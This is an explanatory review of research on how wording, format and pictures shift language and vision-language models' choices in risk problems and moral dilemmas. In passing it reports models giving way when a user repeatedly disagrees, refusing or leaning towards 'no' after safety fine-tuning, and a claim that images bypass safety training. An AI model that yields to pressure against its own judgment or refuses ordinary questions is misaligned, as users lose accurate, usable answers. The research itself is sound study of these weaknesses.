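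The outbreak result could have explanations other than recognition. The explicit mention of deaths may have influenced it, and the two versions may not be logically equivalent. The introduction says that the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, so a reader who is told that 200 are saved is not told that the other 400 die.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) compares famous and unfamiliar problems more directly. The study tested Jev, a specialised model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. In the original framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in every gain run and 97% of loss runs. Its choices barely changed, but the probability it gave the gamble was on average 34 percentage points higher under loss wording. In an edited version of the problem, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points, and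 Jev chose the certain option every time.

The human pattern appeared only in the familiar version, and only in the probabilities. Because there was only one edited scenario, some other difference in content could explain the reversal. A second famous problem gives stronger grounds for suspecting memorisation. It asks whether someone is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The combination can never be more likely. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time. Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim that this proves memorisation, but it does show that a perfect score on the famous version is weak evidence of how a model will do on other versions.

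Changing the topic helps test for recall but is not enough. The storm and wildfire scenarios still have 600 units at stake and a safe option that keeps a third of them, so a model might match them to the disease problem. Researchers can also change the numbers, the odds and the layout. DeKay and colleagues found in 2022 that the human effect survives such changes, so if a model's effect disappears, it probably came from recall of the original problem.

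Another check is to omit the possibility that nobody is saved, or that nobody dies, from the description of the gamble. This removes the framing effect in people, but a model that had only learned the main result would probably still show the effect. Reporting each scenario separately also helps, since an average over all four would have hidden the outbreak scenario's influence on GPT-4.1.

Researchers have to check for recognition one effect at a time, because none of these checks settles the question for other experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in AI agents, found that one effect depended on the task's label while another appeared regardless of the label.

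### Whether reasoning models are immune

Chandramouli and Gernand left out *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, because earlier research had found them largely insensitive to framing. In that research, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave three pairs of money gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The gambles resembled classic ones but used different figures, so that models would be less likely to recall the originals. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were sensitive to the frame and to the order of the options, while the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference.

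However, the two frames in this experiment describe different outcomes, so it is reasonable to answer them differently. In the gain frame of one pair, the choice is between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. In the loss frame, it is between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500.

The consistency score takes this into account by rewarding choices that reverse between the two frames. Someone who wants the highest average payoff should gamble on the gain, which is worth $4,000 on average, and accept the certain loss, which is smaller than the gamble's average loss of $4,000. But the typical human pattern of taking the certain gain and gambling on the loss also gets full marks, while avoiding risk in both frames gets the lowest possible mark. This may be why the human participants scored closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational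 ones.

Every pair also has an answer with a higher expected payoff, and the reasoning models usually gave it. In the disease problem, neither answer has a higher expected payoff. The results of Ge and colleagues therefore show that reasoning models can calculate payoffs reliably, but not that they would answer the disease problem the same way in both frames.

### Advice about the same odds

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, did use logically equivalent descriptions, and found that a reasoning model was quite susceptible to framing. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each with four different chances of success. In one, a user asks whether to put $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that the investment will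 not lead to one. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of matched sets. The rate was 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues had found insensitive to framing. It was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, about 23% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B, a vision-language model tested here on text alone. The seven include the most recent general-purpose models in any experiment described here, but their makers have since released newer ones.

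Few of the changes were complete reversals, so a test that counted only reversals would have missed nearly all of them. Only 0.63% of sets went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse, and almost all the other changes involved "uncertain". In 92% of the changes, the advice moved toward "no" when the wording changed from success to failure, going either from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain".

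Ordinary randomness does not explain the effect of wording either. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, even at temperature 0, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed in 34.3%.

Loss wording made these models more cautious, but it made models gamble in the outbreak and storm scenarios. The two findings are compatible because judging a single action by its chance of failure is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem.

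Information leakage might justify some of the caution. A user who mentions only the chance of failure may be hinting at doubts, and an adviser could reasonably respond to them. But that is a better reason to discuss the doubts than to change the recommendation when the odds are the same.

### Frames beyond gains and losses

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested other kinds of wording on about 24,000 cases, including moral dilemmas, medical triage, court judgments and conflicts between social roles. An AI model rewrote each scenario to emphasise a particular value, such as security, or rewrote the options to stress short-term or long-term consequences or to sound more vivid. They chose the value and time framings to oppose the tested model's original choice. If it had chosen option A, for instance, the new narration emphasised values that favoured B.

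The main results are for three small open models from 2024. The researchers took the majority answer from ten runs for each version. They also measured how often a paraphrase with no deliberate framing changed the decision.

| What changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values emphasised | 39.9% | 36.3% | 47.2% |
| Plain paraphrase, same comparison | 18.0% | 21.4% | 21.5% |
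| Time horizon | 30.2% | 23.0% | 37.9% |
| Plain paraphrase, same comparison | 23.3% | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% | 8.6% | 14.0% |
| Plain paraphrase, same comparison | 18.5% | 11.3% | 14.0% |

Emphasising values changed decisions about twice as often as paraphrasing did. The time frame had a smaller effect, and vivid wording changed decisions no more often than paraphrasing did.

Some of these frames probably changed the facts. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". In the reworded version, the disaster is certain and the sacrifice is the only action that will prevent it. In another dilemma, an option to spend money on a community's immediate needs becomes an option to spend it on enduring needs, which is a different policy. Both rewrites received the highest possible quality score. Some of the changed decisions may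 therefore have been sensible responses to changed facts.

### Reducing the effect

Zhang and colleagues got the best results by rewriting the input. When they replaced each probability statement with a sentence giving the chances of both success and failure, changes in advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. That is about the rate at which the models' advice changed when the same prompt was repeated, as expected, since the replacement makes the two versions identical. The method is practical for a system that can rewrite users' questions before a model answers them, but it does not make the model itself less sensitive to framing.

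Telling the models to identify both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative wording helped less, reducing changes to 22.8%. In Hwang and colleagues' study, telling the three models to evaluate the options objectively raised overall flip rates from 22–32% to 51–53%, and asking for reasoning before the answer also raised them. Random choices between two options would differ half the time, so these prompts may have made the small models' answers more random rather than more sensitive to framing. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that prompts meant to reduce bias reduced some biases but worsened others, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number skews an estimate.

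Hwang and colleagues had more success by changing the models' internal activity. Their method, VALIGN, tells the model to rely on its core values and shifts its internal state towards a pattern recorded when it described those values. It also removes patterns associated with time and vividness. Flip rates fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot apply it to models available only through a company's servers.

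## Language models given reworded moral dilemmas

Gain–loss wording suits problems built around numbers. Most moral dilemmas are easier to reframe by rewording the question, changing the narrator or switching what happens if nobody acts, and researchers have tried all three on language models. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of a reworded question, in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because the first "no" recommends staying and the second recommends leaving.

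### Leaning towards "no" and towards doing nothing

The example illustrates a result from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, asking the models either to decide as a person would or to give advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first of their four studies, in which the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group.

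Two further studies reworded the dilemmas, and the second used everyday conflicts from Reddit. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports that they had 474 and 491 human participants.

Saying "no" too often and doing nothing too often are different biases, although a single question can't separate them. If you are already in the meeting, staying takes no action. A model that prefers inaction will say "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, while a model that favours the word "no" will say it both times. Detecting the preference for inaction, which psychologists call *omission bias*, takes a default switch. Suppose that the meeting has not started and you are sitting beside your roommate, so that helping means staying where you are. A model that now recommends helping, after recommending the meeting before, has followed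 the default. (This switch isn't perfectly clean, because walking out of a call may annoy your colleagues more than joining it late.)

For the Reddit conflicts, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the question was about doing something or not doing it, according to 404 Media. The four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, and most of the models tended to answer "no".

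The preference for inaction was even larger in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not. Testing only the version that required action would have made the models seem about as altruistic as people, while testing only the other would have made them seem almost selfless. Across both versions, the models chose the altruistic option about three-quarters of the time, so they leaned towards altruism as well as inaction.

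The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Both biases appeared in the version that Meta had trained further to work as a chatbot. Neither appeared in the version without that training or in Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. All three started from the same model, so differences in the original training data probably don't explain the result. But one family of models is weak evidence for a general claim about chatbot training.

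Not all newer models lean towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten later models on 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "no" almost as far as the scale allowed. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no clear lean until Huang separated the effect of the answer word from the effects of its position and the verdict it expressed.

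### "He should" and "he should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun applied the same reversal to statements. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from seven fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Some prompts proposed that he should rob the store, and others that he should not. The models had to agree or disagree, and each answered every prompt 30 times.

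Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the acts 24% of the time when the prompt proposed them and 77% of the time when it negated them. Taken literally, this means that a statement that a man should not rob a store made the models about three times as likely to favour the robbery. The raw answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models tended to disagree with the statement under either wording.

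| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Endorsement inferred from "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 21% |

The small models rejected about three-quarters of the proposals, whether the sentence was for or against the act. The larger chatbots have a similar but weaker bias towards "no". If every act were either required or forbidden, a consistent model's two agreement rates would add up to 100%. The US models come close, at 91%, and the Chinese models slightly exceed 100% because they sometimes agreed with both statements.

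Scores on some individual dilemmas changed more than those averages. In the robbery case, the US models' endorsement score rose from 40% to 98% when "should" became "should not", and the Chinese models' score rose from 25% to 41%.

Two annotators read 198 of the replies, including the reasons given after each answer, to determine what the models actually supported. Agree/disagree scoring had counted 102 of these replies as endorsements, but 39 of them (38%) were not. In 25 of the 39, the model's reasoning opposed the act. For example, the model disagrees that the repairman should not rob the store, then explains why robbery is wrong. The answer format made such contradictions easy because the models had to answer before giving reasons. Answers and reasoning contradicted each other, in either direction, in 32% of the coded replies from small open models, compared with 3% to 5% for the commercial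 models.

The annotators' labels imply a much smaller framing effect. When the labels are weighted to represent the full set of replies, the models supported the act in 34% of answers to "should" and 26% of answers to "should not". The agree/disagree scores for all 16 models together are roughly 28% and 42%, a larger gap in the opposite direction. The 34% is based on few replies because the sample deliberately favoured negated wordings, so the change of direction may be due to chance. Still, much of the small models' 53-point swing seems to come from answers that did not match the reasoning attached to them. This mismatch is a problem for any system that acts on the answer alone, but it is different from holding two opposite moral views.

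Someone who thinks the act is optional can consistently reject both statements. Elkins and Chun reply that the annotators found only one response in 198 that called the act permissible but not required. This supports their case but doesn't settle it, because nobody asked the models whether the act was optional, and a model that has to agree or disagree may not mention it. The 25 replies whose reasoning opposed the act are stronger evidence of error, because opposing the act is inconsistent with rejecting the statement that it should not be done.

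At least one result that Elkins and Chun present as a failure looks like consistency. In one dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small open models scored 100% for firing under both wordings, and Elkins and Chun infer that the models ignored the word "not". Under their own scoring, though, these scores mean that the models agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that the soldier should not, which is consistent whether or not firing is right.

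The study also used two longer wordings, such as "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". These produced some of the largest swings, and the small open models reached 100%. However, they also add a goal to the proposal, so they change more than its polarity. The annotators rejected 46% of the supposed endorsements under that wording.

Random variation does not explain the instability, because every model's scores varied more across the four wordings than simulated noise would produce. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the models steadier. Reasoning did help in one direct comparison, where Grok 4.1's average gap between its highest and lowest scores was 47 points without reasoning and 20 points with it.

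### Everyday conflicts and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 conflicts from Reddit, which are closer to what people ask chatbots about than one-line proposals to agree or disagree with. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame in each conflict. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the four judges, rewrite each story in 11 ways, and collected another 129,156 verdicts.

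Surface edits (removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one) flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while changes of viewpoint flipped 24.3%. The noise floor averaged 8.3% and ranged from about 4% to 13% across models.

That floor counts any disagreement among three runs, which makes it too high for this comparison. Each rewritten story received only one verdict, which the researchers compared with the majority verdict from the three original runs. If a story has two plausible verdicts, a fourth run of the same text would differ from that majority only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs would disagree among themselves. This lowers the average floor to between 3% and 6%, so surface edits may change a few verdicts that repetition alone would not. The viewpoint result is well above both floors.

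The 24.3% figure combines two kinds of retelling. One stays in the first person but drops the forum's conventions and ends with "Am I at fault?" The other tells the story in the third person and calls the narrator "the main person", a change of viewpoint that may be more than a change of wording.

The third-person version seems to come from an outsider with no stake in the quarrel, so a reader may reasonably trust it more and reach a different verdict. The first-person retelling gives no such reason to change the verdict, because the same interested party is still giving the same account. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the changed verdicts came from each version.

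Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found that all preserved the core conflict. Their check could catch changed facts, but not changes in how much a reader should trust the narrator. The instructions to the models also varied with the format of the story, so the change in instructions may have caused some of the flips in the models' judgments.

Another set of edits added a sentence meant to sway the model's judgment. The models assigned more blame to narrators who mentioned that most people thought they had overreacted or who admitted to having reacted that way before, and often to narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong. An admission of past behaviour is new evidence, so these results show what persuades the models but are weak evidence about description invariance.

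### How the model has to answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the answering procedure. In one version the models gave a verdict and then explained it, in another they explained first, and a third put the instructions in the system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. They tried the alternatives on 1,200 of the original and rewritten stories. For the same story, verdicts from the procedures with fixed answer labels agreed only 67.6% of the time.

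Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the procedure mattered more than anything else they varied. They may be right, but the sample makes the difference look bigger than it is. It represented the four verdicts equally, including "no one at fault", which changed most easily, and most of its stories had already been rewritten. The 32% disagreement rate therefore isn't directly comparable with the 7.5% and 24.3% from the full collection.

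Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models could not be upheld.

### Switching the default

Cheung and colleagues measured omission bias with only 13 pairs of dilemmas. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a set of 218 in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend could euthanize a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and you decide whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless you intervene, and you decide whether to stop it.

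Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live answers "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the respondent chooses not to act both times even though the outcomes are opposite. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
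| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25% on each bias, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the omission rate alone. The gap is very large for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission bias, but it favoured different outcomes in 29% of pairs, more often than the larger Llama and Qwen models did. This was mostly because it answered "yes" to both questions in a pair. Within each of the three families in the table, the larger model had less omission bias.

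A model that merely favours the word "no" gets the same score as one that prefers inaction, because "no" means inaction in both versions. Cheung and colleagues found both habits in chatbots, and the rates in the table probably mix them. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in half of the second versions would help to separate them, since inaction would then require a "yes".

The way Lee and colleagues chose their dilemmas also raises the rates. They started with 657 pairs based on ambiguous dilemmas and had a language model answer each pair in five roles, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least one role favoured the same outcome in both versions and at least one other role favoured the opposite outcome in both. Omission bias averaged about 30% over the eight models on the pairs they kept, 17% on a random sample of all 657, and 12% on a random sample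 of the rejected pairs. The selection finds contested dilemmas, as intended, but 17% is the better estimate for ambiguous dilemmas in general.

Some of the double refusals may not be errors, since switching the default changes a feature that many people consider morally relevant. The second version of the deer example also has your friend about to act already, so you might defer to the friend's decision without having a general preference for inaction.

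Lee and colleagues also tested four changes to the prompt. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" reduced omission bias and made their answers more consistent. But a lower omission rate sometimes came with more action bias, so measuring the omission rate alone would have made that shift look like an improvement.

### One prompt about a trolley

Researchers who use a single prompt cannot detect any of these effects and can wrongly attribute them to the model's moral outlook. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini about the trolley problem 1,000 times each. They named the problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a "Yes" or "No" answer. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%, which suggested that better reasoning might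 make models more utilitarian.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. He also tried three variants of the prompt. One put "No" before "Yes" in the instructions, another described the whole scenario, and the third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how many of each model's 100 answers to each version were "yes".

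| Case | Model | Original prompt | "No" listed first | Scenario described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Pull the lever | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull the lever | o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull the lever | o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Push the man | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push the man | GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
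| Push the man | o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Push the man | o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

In the last two columns, all four models approved of pulling the lever almost every time, and the apparent difference between reasoning and ordinary models disappeared. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, approved every time even with the original prompt.

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low score to refusals, and 69% of its replies to the original prompt did refuse or avoid a clear answer. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the other 31% split almost evenly, 14 "yes" to 17 "no", whereas a described scenario produced only "yes" answers. So the wording affected which answer the model gave as well as whether it gave one.

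Listing "No" first is the only variant that clearly leaves the question unchanged. Asking whether an act is permissible is different from asking whether to do it, so GPT-4o-mini could call pushing the man permissible and still advise against it without contradicting itself. Its answers about the lever are harder to defend, because it kept saying "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". This suggests that its perfect score reflects a tendency to answer "yes".

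Answers to the original prompt also drifted over time. GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever in 30% of replies on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, although the model version, settings and text were identical. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers. A researcher who tested one frame on the first date and another on the second could have reported a false 16-point framing effect. Measuring the noise floor in one sitting would not have revealed this drift, but running both frames together in random order would have avoided the problem.

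### Where the designs agree

The percentages from these studies can't be ranked against each other. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 24.3% is the share of verdicts that changed, Elkins and Chun's 53 points are the gap between two averages, and the 55% in OMIT is the share of pairs with two "no" answers.

The studies do agree that rewording affects close dilemmas most. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded stories, verdicts flipped most often on those the model had judged inconsistently on repetition. In OMIT, the contested pairs produced more than twice as much omission bias as the rejected pairs. Huang measured each model's stance separately, on rating scales, and found that reversing the question made little difference where the model clearly favoured one side but led to conflicting answers where its stance was nearly balanced. A test made up of easy dilemmas will therefore make almost any model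 look stable.

The studies also agree that the form of the question and the answer can change verdicts substantially even when the story stays the same. The direction of the change varies more between models. Many lean towards "no" or inaction, but GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the lever almost regardless of the question, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. Correcting every model's score by the same amount would therefore make some scores less accurate.

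The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models' answers more consistent. Grok 4.1's answers varied less with reasoning when the proposals changed, and the answers of OpenAI's reasoning models hardly varied on the lever dilemma. On the footbridge dilemma, however, o3 approved of pushing the man in 5% to 43% of its answers, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, never approved.

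## Experiments on vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) can receive a dilemma as typed text, as a picture or as a mixture of the two, so changing the format is itself a reframing. Researchers have tested such changes, put models' verdicts under pressure and added pictures to a story. No published study appears to have run the most obvious test, which is to give VLMs pictured dilemmas with the outcomes worded as lives saved in one version and as deaths in the other.

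### Pressure, invented facts and symbols

Liu and colleagues tested the most models, 23 open ones with roughly 2 to 38 billion parameters. The cases came from Moralise, a benchmark of 2,566 labelled image–text pairs whose pictures are not AI-generated. Some pairs show the wrongdoing in the picture, while others reveal it only in the text. The researchers altered the input in five ways and counted how often each model's verdict changed.

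| What the researchers added | Average flip rate | Steadiest model | Least steady model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented background, typed | 42.5% | 22% | 63% |
| The same background, printed on the picture | 24.7% | 4% | 37% |
| An opening to the reply that favours the opposite verdict | 62.8% | 5% | 90% |
| Repeated disagreement from the user | 59.1% | 14% | 97% |
| A tick or a cross on the picture | 12.5% | 1% | 26% |

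The average over all five was 40.3%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the moral stances of VLMs are highly fragile. They count a changed verdict as a failure because they think the moral context has stayed the same, but that is doubtful for most of these conditions.

Another AI model wrote the invented backgrounds. In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that the backgrounds don't change the moral nature of the case. But according to their appendix, they asked the writing model for a time, place or culture that would reverse the verdict, and told it to present this as real. In one of their examples, the background says that a refugee is a thief, which doesn't justify taking the refugee's children away, so a model should keep its verdict. In other cases, changing the verdict would be reasonable. For example, whether a gesture is disrespectful depends on where people make it.

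The results by topic fit this reading. Typed backgrounds flipped 30% of verdicts about harm and 34% about justice, but 51% about respect and 53% about reciprocity, where customs differ more. Flip rates under user disagreement, which adds no facts about the case, varied much less by topic, from 52% to 63%. Some of the flips in the first row of the table may therefore be sensible responses to false information.

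In the disagreement condition, the user applied social pressure by rejecting the model's answer up to five times and telling it what to answer instead. A change in any round counted as a flip. The models could reply only with a letter, so the test can't distinguish a new moral view from obedience to an instruction. The prewritten opening has a similar problem, because a model that keeps its original verdict has to contradict words that appear to be its own. Both conditions expose weaknesses that matter in practice, but neither is an equivalent reframing.

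The tick or cross comes closest to a logically equivalent reframing, since a mark in the corner of a picture does not change what the people in it are doing. It might suggest somebody's approval, which is a mild form of information leakage. The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues had no baseline. They ran each input once at temperature 0 and did not try a neutral mark, such as a plain circle, so some of the 12.5% may come from the picture being changed in any way.

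A low flip rate can reflect a weakness in the model. LLaVA-v1.6-7B was least affected by the symbols, with a flip rate of about 0.5%, but the researchers suspect that older models like this one resist visual changes because they process images poorly. The same model changed its verdict in 97% of cases when the user disagreed. InternVL3.5-14B was the steadiest model when the reply began with the opposite verdict and the least steady when the text included an invented background. Averaging the five conditions hides these differences.

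Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse the flips. Telling the model to follow its safety policies and ignore misleading content restored 22% of the changed verdicts, and asking it to review its answer restored 38%. But because there are only two possible answers, any further change after a flip restores the original verdict. A review prompt that made models change their answers at random would also restore some verdicts, so the researchers would also need to know how many verdicts that had not flipped were changed by the prompt.

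The two kinds of background offer a cleaner comparison, because the words were the same and only their location differed. They flipped 42.5% of verdicts when typed into the prompt and 24.7% when printed on the picture. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference partly to VLMs' tendency to rely more on typed text than on images. If they are right, moving a dilemma into an image could reduce its influence on the answer.

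### The same dilemma in words and in a picture

Yang and colleagues did this directly. Their images contain both the written dilemma and a drawn scene, so a model that can read them has all the information in the text version. The captions add the model's own long description of the scene, so any difference between the text and caption results should come from the extra detail, while a difference between the caption and image results should come from the picture itself.

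One part of the experiment used nine dilemmas in which acting saves some lives and sacrifices others. The ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed took seven values, from 1:10 to 10:1. To keep other features from mattering, the researchers gave all the characters in a scene the same colour and randomly varied the layout and background.

Given the dilemmas as text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time when it would sacrifice one to save ten. Most models responded to captions much as they did to text. Given images, LLaMA acted 30% to 35% of the time, regardless of how many people would be sacrificed or saved.

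These averages imply that the model's verdicts on text and image differed in at least 20% of cases at the worst ratio and at least 25% at the best. Images made the model more willing to act at the worst ratio and less willing at the best. The two averages must be equal at some ratio in between, and a researcher who tested only that ratio would have found no effect.

Illegible images cannot explain the result. When the models were asked to copy the text in these images, every model's copy matched the original by at least 95%, and LLaMA's matched by 99%. (LLaMA scored only 84% on a separate set of trolley images.) But a model could copy the text perfectly when asked and still fail to weigh the numbers in it.

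Not every model lost its sensitivity to the numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to them about as strongly in images as in text, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-v1.6-34B chose to act in nearly every image but only about 10% of the time in text. Yang and colleagues say that visual input bypassed the model's safety training. A simpler possibility is that the model tended to say "yes" whenever the question was inside a picture. The researchers could test this by asking it whether to refrain from acting.

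The experiment also varied whether the plan used someone's death as a means of saving others or caused it as a side effect. In text, LLaMA's odds of acting were about a third lower when the death was a means. With captions they were about a fifth lower, and with images they were about 6% higher. In text, the models strongly favoured saving humans over animals, children over the elderly and civilians over criminals, but with images most of these preferences shrank towards zero.

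That last finding is hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper. Yang and colleagues say images amplify demographic bias, because the characters' features accounted for 58% of the explained influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions with captions and 95% with images. But these are shares of a total, and the share due to the numbers fell from about 22% to under 5%. The features' share could have risen because other factors mattered less, even if the features' own effect did not grow.

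The paper also has weak evidence on refusals. It describes Gemini's refusal rate as high in text and near zero in images, but the rates were about 1% in text and 0.5% in images for one set of dilemmas, and 0.55% and 0.06% for another.

Yang and colleagues report that models answered identical inputs less consistently when the inputs were images, which is their most useful secondary result for reframing tests. A researcher who compares text with images therefore needs a separate noise floor for each, because one measured on text would be too low for images.

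### Intuition or inattention

To explain the flattened curves, Yang and colleagues borrow a theory from psychology in which people have a fast, emotional way of judging and a slower, deliberate one. They propose that pictures push VLMs towards something like the fast way.

The human evidence on mental pictures comes mainly from three experiments by the psychologists Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene, reported in *You See, the Ends Don’t Justify the Means* (2012). In the first, people took matched visual and verbal memory tasks, and those who leaned towards visual thinking were more likely to object to sacrificing one person for the good of many. In the second, people judged dilemmas while doing a visual task, a verbal task or no other task, and the visual task made them object less. The third suggested that visual thinking increases objections because people tend to picture the harmful act more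 than the lives it saves. Greene says in WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012) that a description may trigger emotion only once the listener has pictured the event.

Participants in these experiments formed their own images, so the results don't show how people would judge a dilemma presented as a picture. The Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world about driverless-car crashes, used drawn scenes, but it was designed to compare the characters in them rather than to compare pictures with text.

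If VLMs responded to pictures as Amit and Greene's participants responded to mental images, pictures should strengthen the models' objections to sacrificing people. With images, LLaMA became less willing to sacrifice one person for ten but more willing to sacrifice ten for one, and it stopped treating the use of a person as a means as a reason against acting. An emotional aversion to harm would not produce that pattern.

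Inattention explains it better. A model that gives less weight to the image will respond less to the numbers, the characters and whether a death is a means or a side effect, and its answers will move towards some default. The weaker effect of the printed backgrounds in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests inattention.

*MM-SCALE* had six VLMs rate how acceptable an action was, given a picture of the situation, and explain their ratings. When an explanation seemed to rely on the picture, the researchers replaced the picture with a grey patch, and the rating often stayed the same. When the explanation relied on text, removing the description of the action changed the rating considerably more often. The models could describe what was in the picture without it affecting their judgment. The six included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

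The form of a question may affect whether a VLM answers it correctly. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs ordinary questions about pictures, such as how many objects there were, and kept those the models answered correctly in their own words. They then rephrased these as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On a standard set of questions, three models, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V, got at least one of the new versions wrong in more than 15% of cases. Questions about counting and spatial relations were among the worst affected.

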